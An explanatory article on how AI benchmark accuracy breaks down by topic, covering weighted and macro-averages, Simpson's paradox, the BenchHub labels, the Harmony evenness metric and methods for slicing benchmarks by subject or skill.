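# Average benchmark scores and accuracy by topic in the evaluation of AI models

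## What a benchmark score is and how it breaks down by topic

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task, called an item, has a marking rule for whether the model's answer counts as correct. Developers usually publish aggregate accuracy, which is the share of all items that the model answers correctly.

An overall accuracy score can hide large differences between topics. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results of GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. The model got 75.1% of the items on counting combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on working out geometric relationships with trigonometry. Newer models get nearly all of MATH right, but a spread like this was not unusual at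 the time. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 breakdown of MATH by Didolkar and colleagues in which topic scores ranged from 27% to 74% and the overall score was 54%. As a forecast for a particular topic, the overall score could have been up to 27 points too high or 20 points too low.

### The table behind the scores

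All of these percentages come out of one table. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell holds a 1 if the model answered that item correctly and a 0 if it did not. Write $x_{m,i}$ for the cell of model $m$ and item $i$. On a benchmark of $N$ items, the aggregate accuracy of model $m$ is the average of its row:

$$A_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{m,i}$$

A topic slice is the subset $S$ of items that belong to one topic or skill. Topic accuracy is the same average over that subset alone:

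$$A_m(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} x_{m,i}$$

A model's topic profile is the set of its accuracies on each topic. Here is an invented example with two models and eight items, four in algebra (A1 to A4) and four in geometry (G1 to G4).

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | Algebra | Geometry | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
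| Model Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

A leaderboard would show P and Q as tied. Both models miss G2 and G4, and with many more models in the table, the average of each column would roughly measure how hard that item is. A row average mixes this information about the items with information about the model.

The value in each cell depends on the rule used to mark the answer. By far the most common rule is exact match, where a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, found exact match in 81.3% of them, at least as part of the scoring. On MATH, the program looks for the final answer inside a marked box and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Other benchmarks give partial credit or ask a second model to judge, and some evaluators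 run each item several times, so a cell can hold a fraction, but the averages are calculated the same way. If a rule fails to recognise a correct answer, the table shows a 0, just as it does for a wrong answer.

Breaking a score down by topic also requires a topic label for each item. Often the benchmark's creators assign these labels, but some methods create topics automatically. The two categories in the GPT-4o mini example came from one such method and are narrower than MATH's own labels.

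### How MMLU and MATH got their topics

Work on topic scores often uses two benchmarks with human-made labels. The older is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate admissions test. They sorted the questions into 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. Some subjects also have a level, so high school psychology and professional psychology are separate subjects. Every subject has at least 100 test items, which is more than most exams for people contain, according to the paper.

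The subject labels mattered from the start because scores varied so much between subjects. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, averaged 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. It scored 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. It also did better in college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), which would be strange for a person. Ordinary intuitions about which topics build on others are therefore an unreliable guide to a model's strengths and weaknesses.

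MATH followed about six months later. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a full written solution, a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and one of seven subject labels: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Within each subject, level 1 marks the problems people find easiest and level 5 the hardest, so level 3 problems in geometry and prealgebra may not be equally hard.

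The models of 2021 did so badly that their topic scores are close to zero. The best average was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 7.1% in geometry after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), but 1.0% when it only saw a few worked examples in its prompt. In counting and probability, the two set-ups scored nearly the same, at 4.1% and 4.5%. A topic profile therefore depends on both the model and how it was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of government bodies, warns that a prompt which suits a model badly gives little information about what the model could do with a better one.

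Frontier models have since saturated both benchmarks, which in the Network's usage means that performance no longer separates the high scorers from one another. The 2021 MATH paper extrapolated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%, and called this impractical. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.994 for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. That is three wrong answers, which are too few to show how accuracy varies across the seven subjects, and whichever subject they happen to fall in will look like the weak one.

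*The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, by Wolfe, describes how MMLU scores also flattened out, leading other researchers to build harder successors. One of them, MMLU-Pro, merged the 57 subjects into 14 domains, increased the answer options from four to ten, and removed 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight models could already answer. A topic breakdown of a current frontier model therefore needs a benchmark on which the model still often fails. MMLU and MATH remain useful for smaller models, and much of the research on topic scores uses them.

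### Why one number became the custom

The questions had topic labels from the beginning, but most people only ever see the average, partly because it is more convenient. Twenty models tested on 57 subjects produce 1,140 scores, too many for a reader to rank the models from, while twenty averages are easy to rank. A single number also makes it easy to plot progress over the years. And an average over fourteen thousand questions varies far less by chance than an average over a hundred.

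In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that average scores are convenient but attribute much of their use to the field's habits. Leaderboards and competitions award prestige, and sometimes money, for beating the best existing score. Conference papers have strict page limits and short deadlines, and most present a new algorithm and use the evaluation to show that it works. Many datasets also lack the detailed labels needed for a breakdown.

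Early pressure to report more than an overall score came largely from research on fairness, where the topics are groups of people. The standard example, retold by Burnell and colleagues, is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face classifiers. One system sorted faces into male and female with 90% accuracy overall, but it was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and about lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. An overall score also depends on the mix of test items, so the same system would have scored far higher on a test set of light-skinned faces. The weighting of topics has the same effect on a benchmark like MMLU.

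Based on cases like this, Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers report results by the features of a problem that are likely to affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features on purpose, and release the item-by-item results, meaning the table of ones and zeros. The last recommendation is probably the most useful, because the table lets anyone group the items in ways the original researchers never thought of, without rerunning the evaluation. Releasing these results was also far from normal practice. In a 2018 analysis that the article cites, 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. The article also acknowledges that labelling items takes labour and that small groups of items can show patterns that are due to chance. To guard against chance patterns, it recommends large and varied sets of items, corrections for the number of comparisons,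 and choosing the features before looking at the results.

Bean and colleagues also recommend that a benchmark for something with several components should measure each component separately, and the Network's 2026 guidance uses nearly the same wording. Reuel and colleagues have built a reporting system around this idea. While leaderboards and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model) mostly list a model, a benchmark and a score, this system files every score under five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the split, and the metric. For example, algebra is a split of MATH. Readers can then trace a headline score to the part of the benchmark it is based on.

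Papers that introduce a new benchmark often break down its scores. In the review by Bean and colleagues, reviewers answered whether each paper gave scores for any specific subset of the task, and recorded 363 yeses and 91 noes, or about 80% yes. That figure needs some discounting, because the question gave difficulty as its example of a subset, so a paper that only split its items into easy and hard would count. The answers also depended on judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed on this question 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The review covered only papers at six leading conferences, which leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own.

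Even after the discount, the count suggests that the shortage of subscores arises after a benchmark's release. A benchmark's creators typically publish some subscores for the few models they test at launch, but later developers run the benchmark on their own models and report only the average. The review has firmer evidence that statistical analysis is also scarce. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most published subscores probably come with no indication of how much they could have varied by chance.

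### What a low topic score leaves open

A developer who sees that GPT-4o mini scored 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry needs to answer several questions about that score before using it to make a decision.

A low score on one topic may be due to chance. A model that gets 83 items right out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide to reporting evaluation results. That is the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, and it gets wider when a topic has fewer questions. Chance is a bigger problem when someone picks out the lowest of fifty topic scores, since that score is likely to be low partly because of bad luck.

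A low score on a topic may come from hard or faulty items. Trigonometry problems could be harder than counting problems for every model and every student, in which case 49.1% might be a respectable result. Some items also have wrong answers in the answer key. An audit of MMLU that Wolfe describes flagged 57% of the virology questions it checked, compared with an estimated 6.5% for the whole benchmark.

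It is also unclear whether geometry is a separate ability. If models that are good at one topic are almost always good at the others, a low geometry score may mostly mean that the model is weak in general and the geometry questions are hard.

Even if the weakness is real, the score doesn't show its cause. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the order of operations in arithmetic, it gave the rule correctly, starting with parentheses, exponents, and multiplication, but it then completed $(1+1) \times 2$ with 3. A model can score low in elementary mathematics because its training didn't cover the rule or because it can state the rule but fails to apply it, and the two problems call for different remedies.

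The last uncertainty is whether more training data on the topic would help. An early attempt in the MMLU paper, on professional law, was rather discouraging. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on about 2,000 additional law questions, and it scored 32.8%. Training it on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before the same fine-tuning raised the score to 36.1%. Guessing would score 25%.

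## The average as a weighted mix of topics

Aggregate accuracy is a weighted mean of topic accuracies, in which each topic counts in proportion to its share of the benchmark's items. To derive this, split the $N$ items into topic slices $S_1, \dots, S_T$ so that every item belongs to exactly one slice. In slice $S_t$, model $m$ gets $|S_t|\,A_m(S_t)$ items right, which is the size of the slice times the topic accuracy. Adding up the slices and dividing by $N$ gives

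$$A_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|\,A_m(S_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,A_m(S_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{|S_t|}{N}$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are the same for every model that takes the test. They depend only on how many questions the creators included on each topic. For MMLU, those numbers probably depended a lot on what students could find for free online.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 items in three topics.

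| | Items | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 500 | 50% | 90% | 78% |
| Geometry | 200 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chemistry | 300 | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean over items | | | 79% | 79% |
| Mean over topics | | | 73.3% | 79.3% |

Model A's aggregate is $0.5 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 80 = 79$, and model B's is $0.5 \times 78 + 0.2 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 80 = 79$. Researchers call this mean over items the micro-average, and it is the same thing as aggregate accuracy. The macro-average is the plain mean of the topic accuracies, with every topic counted equally:

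$$A^{\text{macro}}_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_m(S_t)$$

On the macro-average, B is six points ahead, because A's poor geometry now counts for a third of the score instead of a fifth.

The models tie at 79% only because of how many items the test has on each topic. Both score 80% in chemistry, so A's lead over B in points is $12\,w_{\text{algebra}} - 30\,w_{\text{geometry}}$, which is zero only if the test has exactly 2.5 times as many algebra items as geometry items. Replacing ten geometry items with ten algebra items would put A ahead by 0.4 points. Someone who needs a model mainly for geometry might weight the topics 20% algebra, 50% geometry and 30% chemistry. With the same accuracy on each topic, A would then average 67% and B 79.6%.

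The macro-average gives every topic the same weight, so no topic can dominate it, but the result depends on how the benchmark's creators divided the questions into topics. Suppose they had split geometry into plane and solid geometry, and each model scored the same on both halves as it did on the whole. A's macro-average would drop from 73.3% to 67.5%, while its micro-average would stay at 79%. A macro-average is a good choice if the topics are the units the reader cares about, such as the subjects a tutoring service offers, but a poor one if they are just a convenient way to organize the questions.

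### Uneven weights in real benchmarks

Some benchmarks have much more uneven weights than the invented test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 very difficult questions in over a hundred academic subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%. A ten-point improvement in mathematics therefore raises a model's overall score by about four points, while the same improvement in engineering raises it by 0.4. A macro-average over these eight groups would cut the weight of mathematics to 12.5%.

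Phan and colleagues deliberately emphasised mathematics because they wanted problems that test deep reasoning, which they consider useful in many academic fields. The way they collected questions probably shaped the rest of the mix. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, with a prize pool of $500,000, and the organisers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers. A subject's share would therefore depend on how many of its experts took part and how badly the models did on their questions, and wouldn't measure how often people ask AI models about that subject.

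A benchmark can weight topics unevenly even when one person builds it from scratch. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) compared nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 script-generated multiple-choice items in 16 topics. The largest topic, applying rules, has 110 items, while six topics have only 50 each. The headline figures, such as 75.67% for the best model, are means over items, so the six largest topics have 52% of the weight. In a macro-average, which weights topics equally, they would have 37.5%.

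The mix in that benchmark also determines the score expected from random guessing. It has 611 items with four options, 162 with three and 312 with two, so guessing would get about 33.4% right. Two of the nine models scored below that, at 32.07% and 30.05%. The scoring also marks badly formatted answers wrong, which may explain part of the lowest score. A reader who assumed that every item had four options would take an average of 33% for modest competence.

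### Simpson's paradox

If one model does better than another in every topic of a test, it always has the higher average score, because the gap between their averages is the weighted sum of their gaps in each topic. If the two models are tested on different mixes of topics, the one that does better in every topic can have the lower average.

Two more invented models, X and Y, score 90% and 85% in algebra, and 50% and 40% in geometry. X's test was 20% algebra and 80% geometry, so its aggregate is $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 50 = 58\%$. Y's test was 80% algebra and 20% geometry, so its aggregate is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 40 = 76\%$. Y's aggregate is 18 points higher even though X is better at both topics. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled total.

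Benchmarks in different languages can share a name but cover different mixes of topics, which makes it easy to compare their scores by mistake. In KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are on STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), according to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a paper on what existing benchmarks contain. More than half of the questions in the English MMLU are on the humanities and social sciences. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a Brazilian benchmark, has another mix. Of its 4,515 questions from university entrance exams, 36.9% are on natural sciences, 28.2% on human sciences such as history and geography, 18.0% on languages and 16.8% on mathematics, so its STEM share is about 54%.

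Now imagine a model that is equally good in all three languages, with 80% on STEM questions and 90% on everything else.

| Test | STEM share | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, with KMMLU's mix | 76.1% | 82.4% |
| Portuguese, with the Brazilian exams' mix | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| English, assuming 40% STEM | 40% | 86.0% |

Someone who saw only the average scores would conclude that the model is 3.6 points weaker in Korean than in English. Even if it were two points better in Korean on both kinds of question, it would average 84.4% in Korean and still seem weaker.

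The standard way to compare averages from tests with different topic mixes is to recompute them all with the same mix, as demographers do with age when they compare death rates between countries. This requires topic labels that mean the same thing in each test. It also requires enough items in each topic, since giving 30% of the weight to a topic with a dozen items makes the average noisy.

### Labelling 839,000 questions

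A benchmark's name is a weak guide to its mix of topics. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* presents BenchHub, a collection built to show what benchmarks contain. It has 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages, mostly English and Korean. Each item has labels on six dimensions. Three describe the dataset the item comes from: task type, answer format, and whether the model needs external tools such as a web browser. The other three describe the item itself: its subject, the skill it needs (knowledge, reasoning, or value and alignment), and whether it concerns a particular culture. The subject labels cover six broad categories (Science, Technology, Humanities and Social Science, Art and Sports, Culture, and Social Intelligence) and 64 narrower ones.

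There are too many items for people to label by hand. A large language model assigns the dataset labels from each dataset's documentation, and a smaller model, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 that the researchers fine-tuned for the job, labels the individual items. On validation sets, the small model labelled the skill correctly for 96.7% of items, cultural specificity for 98.6% and the subject for 87.1%. The paper reports that its results are robust to labelling errors of up to 1.5%, far below the roughly 13% error rate for subjects. An item can also have several subject labels, and then the subject shares no longer add up to 100% and the weighted-mean formula doesn't apply exactly.

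The labels show that general-purpose benchmarks have quite different mixes of topics. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and more than half in both MMLU and MixEval, a benchmark meant to resemble real user queries. By these labels, 65.1% of the English items fall outside the subjects that their benchmark's creators advertised. For example, ToolBench, a test of how well models use software tools, has items that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Labelling errors probably inflate that percentage, but they are too rare to account for most of it.

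The researchers then tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean items. The models came from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Olmo 3) and had about 4 to 80 billion parameters. In English, the typical model's best and worst ranks across the six subjects were five places apart. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) swapped order between the Science ranking and the Art and Sports ranking. That is a lot for someone choosing between two particular models, but about half of the pairs would swap if the two rankings were unrelated. A model's rank in science therefore still gives a fair amount of information about its rank in art and sports.

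The most direct evidence that averages hide differences comes from pairs of models whose overall scores were within five points of each other. For each pair, the researchers calculated a profile gap, which is the mean absolute difference between the two models' accuracies across the categories of one dimension:

$$G(m, m') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| A_m(S_t) - A_{m'}(S_t) \right|$$

Among these pairs, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, while the median profile gap was 4.70 points for subjects, 5.02 for skills and 4.49 for cultural specificity. The largest gap for subjects was 8.46 points. The overall difference keeps the signs of the topic differences, so a model's lead in science can cancel its deficit in the arts, whereas the profile gap ignores the signs. Part of any profile gap is chance, because even two equally good models would differ a little in each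 category, but median gaps about four times the median overall difference suggest that many of the topic differences cancel in the average.

Next, the researchers varied the mix by building 1,000-item test sets in four ways, 100 times each: at random, balanced by subject, with MixEval's subject mix, and with Chatbot Arena's. Depending on the method, a model's accuracy moved by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and by as much as 7.25. In a little over half of the comparisons between two methods, the difference in a model's ranks was statistically significant. With 100 repetitions, even a small shift is enough for significance, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret. A shift of three to five points is larger than the typical gap between the near-tied models and would often be enough to reorder them.

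It is less clear whether this matters for choosing a model. The researchers built test sets for five imaginary applications and compared each ranking with the one from a subject-balanced set. For an English legal chatbot, the best two models swapped places and one of the top five dropped out. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same and two of the other three changed. The paper emphasises that the top five changed every time, but in these two cases the best model on the subject-balanced set still ranked first or second on the tailored one.

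### Harmony, a score for evenness

Because an average can hide differences between topics, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi recommend reporting a second number, Harmony, next to accuracy (*The Flaw of Averages*, 2025). Harmony runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the topics are similar in size and the model's accuracy is similar in all of them.

The calculation begins by dividing the benchmark into $k$ clusters $S_1, \dots, S_k$. Their weights $w_i$ and the overall accuracy $\mu$ are the same as in the weighted-mean formula. Each cluster then gets a closeness score, which is 1 if the model's accuracy there equals $\mu$ and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

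$$K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{A_m(S_i) - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the score falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying each closeness score by the cluster's weight, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives $p_i$. Harmony is the normalised entropy of these values, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

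$$p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

The invented model A scores 90% in algebra, 50% in geometry and 80% in chemistry, which gives a $b$ of about 0.148 and closeness scores of 0.58, 0.02 and 1.00. Geometry is so far from the mean that its $p_i$ is only 0.01, compared with 0.49 for algebra and 0.51 for chemistry, and Harmony is 0.67. For the invented model B, the closeness scores are all equal, so the $p_i$ are just the topic weights and Harmony is 0.94. It is below 1 only because the topics differ in size.

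Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and prefer benchmarks where it has a high mean and a low variance across the models. They worry about benchmarks like ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions in which biology outweighs geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model that is mostly good at biology can look good at science.

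They also pruned the benchmarks by removing items that were too similar to others, and removed more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy barely changed on the high-Harmony benchmarks but changed significantly on the low-Harmony ones. This is expected from the weighted-mean formula, because changing the weights only matters if accuracy differs between topics, and because the low-Harmony benchmarks lost more items.

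Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families, where Harmony fell with size, and more evenly in Gemma and OLMo, where it rose. The researchers also tracked Harmony in two OLMo 2 models during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. It dipped early and then rose steadily while overall accuracy improved only a little. If that pattern is general, models keep improving in their weaker areas after their average accuracy has nearly stopped rising. Two models from one family are weak evidence for this, and the researchers present these trends as observations without a causal explanation.

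Uzunoğlu and colleagues' argument for Harmony starts from the assumption that even performance is desirable. If a model scores about the same on every topic, its average describes it well on each of them. But topics differ in difficulty, and 95% on prealgebra and 60% on quantum mechanics may be just what a competent model should score. A benchmark could also reach high Harmony because its creators happened to write easy questions on hard subjects. Low Harmony can result from uneven ability in the model, uneven difficulty in the questions, or both, and one can't tell which from the score alone.

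The formula has two further problems. It doesn't measure how accurate the model is overall, so a model that scored 25% by guessing in every topic of the invented test would get 0.94, the same as B. The bandwidth is also calculated from the spread of the model's own accuracies, so it partly cancels the spread that the formula should measure. For example, a model with 84.5% in algebra, 64.5% in geometry and 79.5% in chemistry also averages 79%, and its Harmony is 0.67, the same as A's, although its topics are only half as far from the mean.

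A more basic difficulty is that the clusters come from the model's own predictions. Two items count as similar if the model's probabilities over possible answers are distributed similarly for both, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the items into between 2 and 20 groups. Each model therefore has its own set of clusters, so comparing Harmony between two models does not compare them over the same topics. The method might also group questions by how confident the model is, in which case accuracy would differ between clusters almost by construction.

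Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the method on data where they knew the topics. They used an artificial benchmark with four domains and four high school subjects from MMLU, varied one domain's share of the items between 30% and 70%, and found that the estimated Harmony closely followed the true value. This is decent evidence that the clusters can recover broad school subjects, but weaker evidence for a benchmark like ARC-Easy, whose topics overlap and where nobody knows the right division in advance. For most purposes, I expect a list of accuracies by human-labeled topic to be more useful than Harmony, since readers can see which topic is low.

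### Near-ties among the newest models

The weights matter for current frontier models too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a more elaborate kind of average that combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A programmer who chose by the overall index would therefore have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering. These gaps are small, and the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*, lists Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164, so a difference of two points may be within the index's own variation.

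A model at the top of the index may still do poorly on work that the index leaves out. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand against the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, including the two in the title. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top the index.

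Tasks that are hard for programs to mark have a weight close to zero in an index of automatically marked benchmarks, so a model can be far behind on them with little effect on its score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found in October that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involve judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65% each. According to Mantell and Stewart, the round had only 11 tasks, so the tie is rough and one or two results could move either average.

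The hand-graded test has its own mix of topics, which changes. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered helps keep a test informative, but it lowers the models' averages even though the models haven't changed.

### When the average is the right number

Aggregate accuracy estimates how often a model will be right in use if the benchmark's mix of topics matches the questions the model will face. A weak topic that rarely comes up then deserves its small weight. But people disagree about the mix. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose domains by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design,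 cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it despite weak results in software engineering. That ranking is informative for readers who share their priorities, but a city government would want different weights.

The average works well for tracking progress on a fixed test. The weights stay the same from year to year, so Simpson's paradox cannot arise. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* calls aggregate scores vital for tracking progress at a high level. If one model is at least as good as another in every topic, its average will be at least as high whatever the weights.

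Any average is the wrong summary for work that is useful only when every part is right. In the October round, the leading models met 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. An employer deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know the share of tasks that meet the full standard, which was zero in that round.

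## Ways of dividing a benchmark into topics

Every topic score depends on a choice about which items belong together. For example, a question like those in MATH might give a right triangle with legs of length $x$ and $x+7$ and a hypotenuse of length 13, and ask for $x$. A benchmark's author would probably label this question geometry, but solving it takes both the Pythagorean theorem and a quadratic equation, $x^2+7x-60=0$, whose positive root is 5. A model that understands triangles but makes mistakes with quadratics would lose a point in geometry.

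The subject of a benchmark question is what it is about, while a skill is something a model has to do to answer it. A question's failure pattern is the list of models that get it wrong. If the models that fail a question about triangles also fail one about a firm's most profitable price, the two questions may share a difficulty even though their subjects differ.

The way a benchmark is divided can change which weaknesses its scores reveal. Suppose a benchmark has 100 geometry items, 30 of which need a quadratic equation, and 100 algebra items, 20 of which need one. A model gets 30% of the quadratic items right and 90% of the others. Its accuracy is 72% in geometry and 78% in algebra, which looks like a mild weakness in two subjects. Grouping the 50 quadratic items together would show a single severe weakness, with 30% accuracy.

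Slicing a benchmark by skill puts an item that needs several skills in several slices, so a wrong answer counts against all of them. Suppose 40 of the geometry items need the Pythagorean theorem, including the 30 with quadratics. If the model gets 9 of the 30 quadratic items and 9 of the other 10 right, it scores 45% on the theorem and seems weak at it, although its mistakes are mostly in the algebra. Putting each item in only one slice avoids the double counting but hides the other skills the item needs.

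A second choice is how broad to make the topics. Dividing MATH's 5,000 test items into seven subjects leaves an average of about 700 items per subject, while dividing them into 500 skills leaves only ten per skill. With ten items, one lucky answer raises the score by ten percentage points. Broad topics give steadier scores, but a developer who learns that a model is weak in "algebra" still doesn't know which problems to collect.

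### Labels from authors and textbooks

The simplest way to divide a benchmark is by the labels that come with it. These require no extra work from the user, and people can check them, but many benchmarks have few or none. Benchmark authors also choose their labels independently, so a reader can't safely pool "algebra" items from two benchmarks. BenchHub, the collection of 839,000 relabelled items, was an attempt to solve that problem for subject labels.

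Labels attached afterwards can only divide the questions already collected. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) describes a system, FLAME, that fixes the list of topics first and then generates questions for each one. A domain expert chooses textbooks, whose major parts become areas and whose chapters become competencies within those areas. The expert then resolves overlaps between books, which takes a few hours.

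Two language models produce the questions. The designer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarises a chapter as a set of concepts and the links between them. It then builds a solution in steps, each applying something from the chapter, before writing a multiple-choice question that those steps answer. The verifier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, checks the steps, the correct option and the wrong ones. Questions that fail go back for repair, and the system drops those that still fail after a set number of attempts. The designer builds the solution first mainly because checking a written solution is easier than solving a problem from scratch.

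Every finished question has a label for its area, its competency and the kind of thinking it requires. The last label comes from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranges from recalling facts to creating something new. Islam and colleagues kept only hard questions at the four higher levels (apply, analyse, evaluate and create), because the easy and medium ones mostly tested definitions and showed little difference between the models.

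The three benchmarks cover machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. Experts solved a random 10% of each and found wrong answers in 3% of the sampled machine learning questions and in none of the finance ones. Both rates are below MMLU's 6.5% and the roughly 5% an audit found in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each benchmark tests its competencies almost evenly, while older benchmarks leave large parts of a field untested.

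This is probably the cleanest way to get a topic profile, but the topics are still only chapters. A skill used throughout the book, such as manipulating probabilities, gets no separate score. Each finance benchmark also rests on a single textbook, so it reflects one author's or one team's view of the field. The twelve models tested included those that wrote and checked the questions. This could favour those models, since a model is unlikely to write many questions around ideas it hasn't learned.

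### Skill-slices from worked solutions

The skills a question tests are often clear only from its solution. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solve about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and identify the skills from its solutions. Eleven of the benchmarks combine images with text, and the twelfth, MMLU-Pro, has only text.

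GPT-4o is prompted to write a step-by-step solution in which each step uses one skill, and to give each skill several names, from broad to narrow. For a question about sheet music, one step might be labeled "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". Each name creates a possible slice, so the same item appears in both broad and narrow slices. A simpler prompt for only a list of skills produced 6.3 skills per item instead of 10, and more names that applied to hardly any other item.

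The 46,000 solutions contained about 128,000 different skill names. Only 278 of them applied to at least 100 items, the minimum the researchers required for a slice. Merging names with nearly identical meanings, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation", raised the number to 332. Pooling the twelve benchmarks produced 51% more slices than dividing each one separately, because a skill that is rare in one benchmark may be common across all twelve.

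To check such labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed each item's skills with an equal number of unrelated ones and asked three other models which skills were relevant. The unrelated skills guard against a checker that approves everything. On average, the checkers judged 94.1% of the skills GPT-4o had assigned to be relevant. People who reviewed 640 skills approved 95.7% and agreed with the automatic checkers 92.8% of the time.

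The approval rate was about the same for items that GPT-4o answered wrongly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o misread the notes on a staff but still listed the skills that the question needs. A method that worked only on solved items would miss the hard items, which are the ones worth studying. The researchers warn that the result may not hold on harder benchmarks, and recommend repeating the check on each new one.

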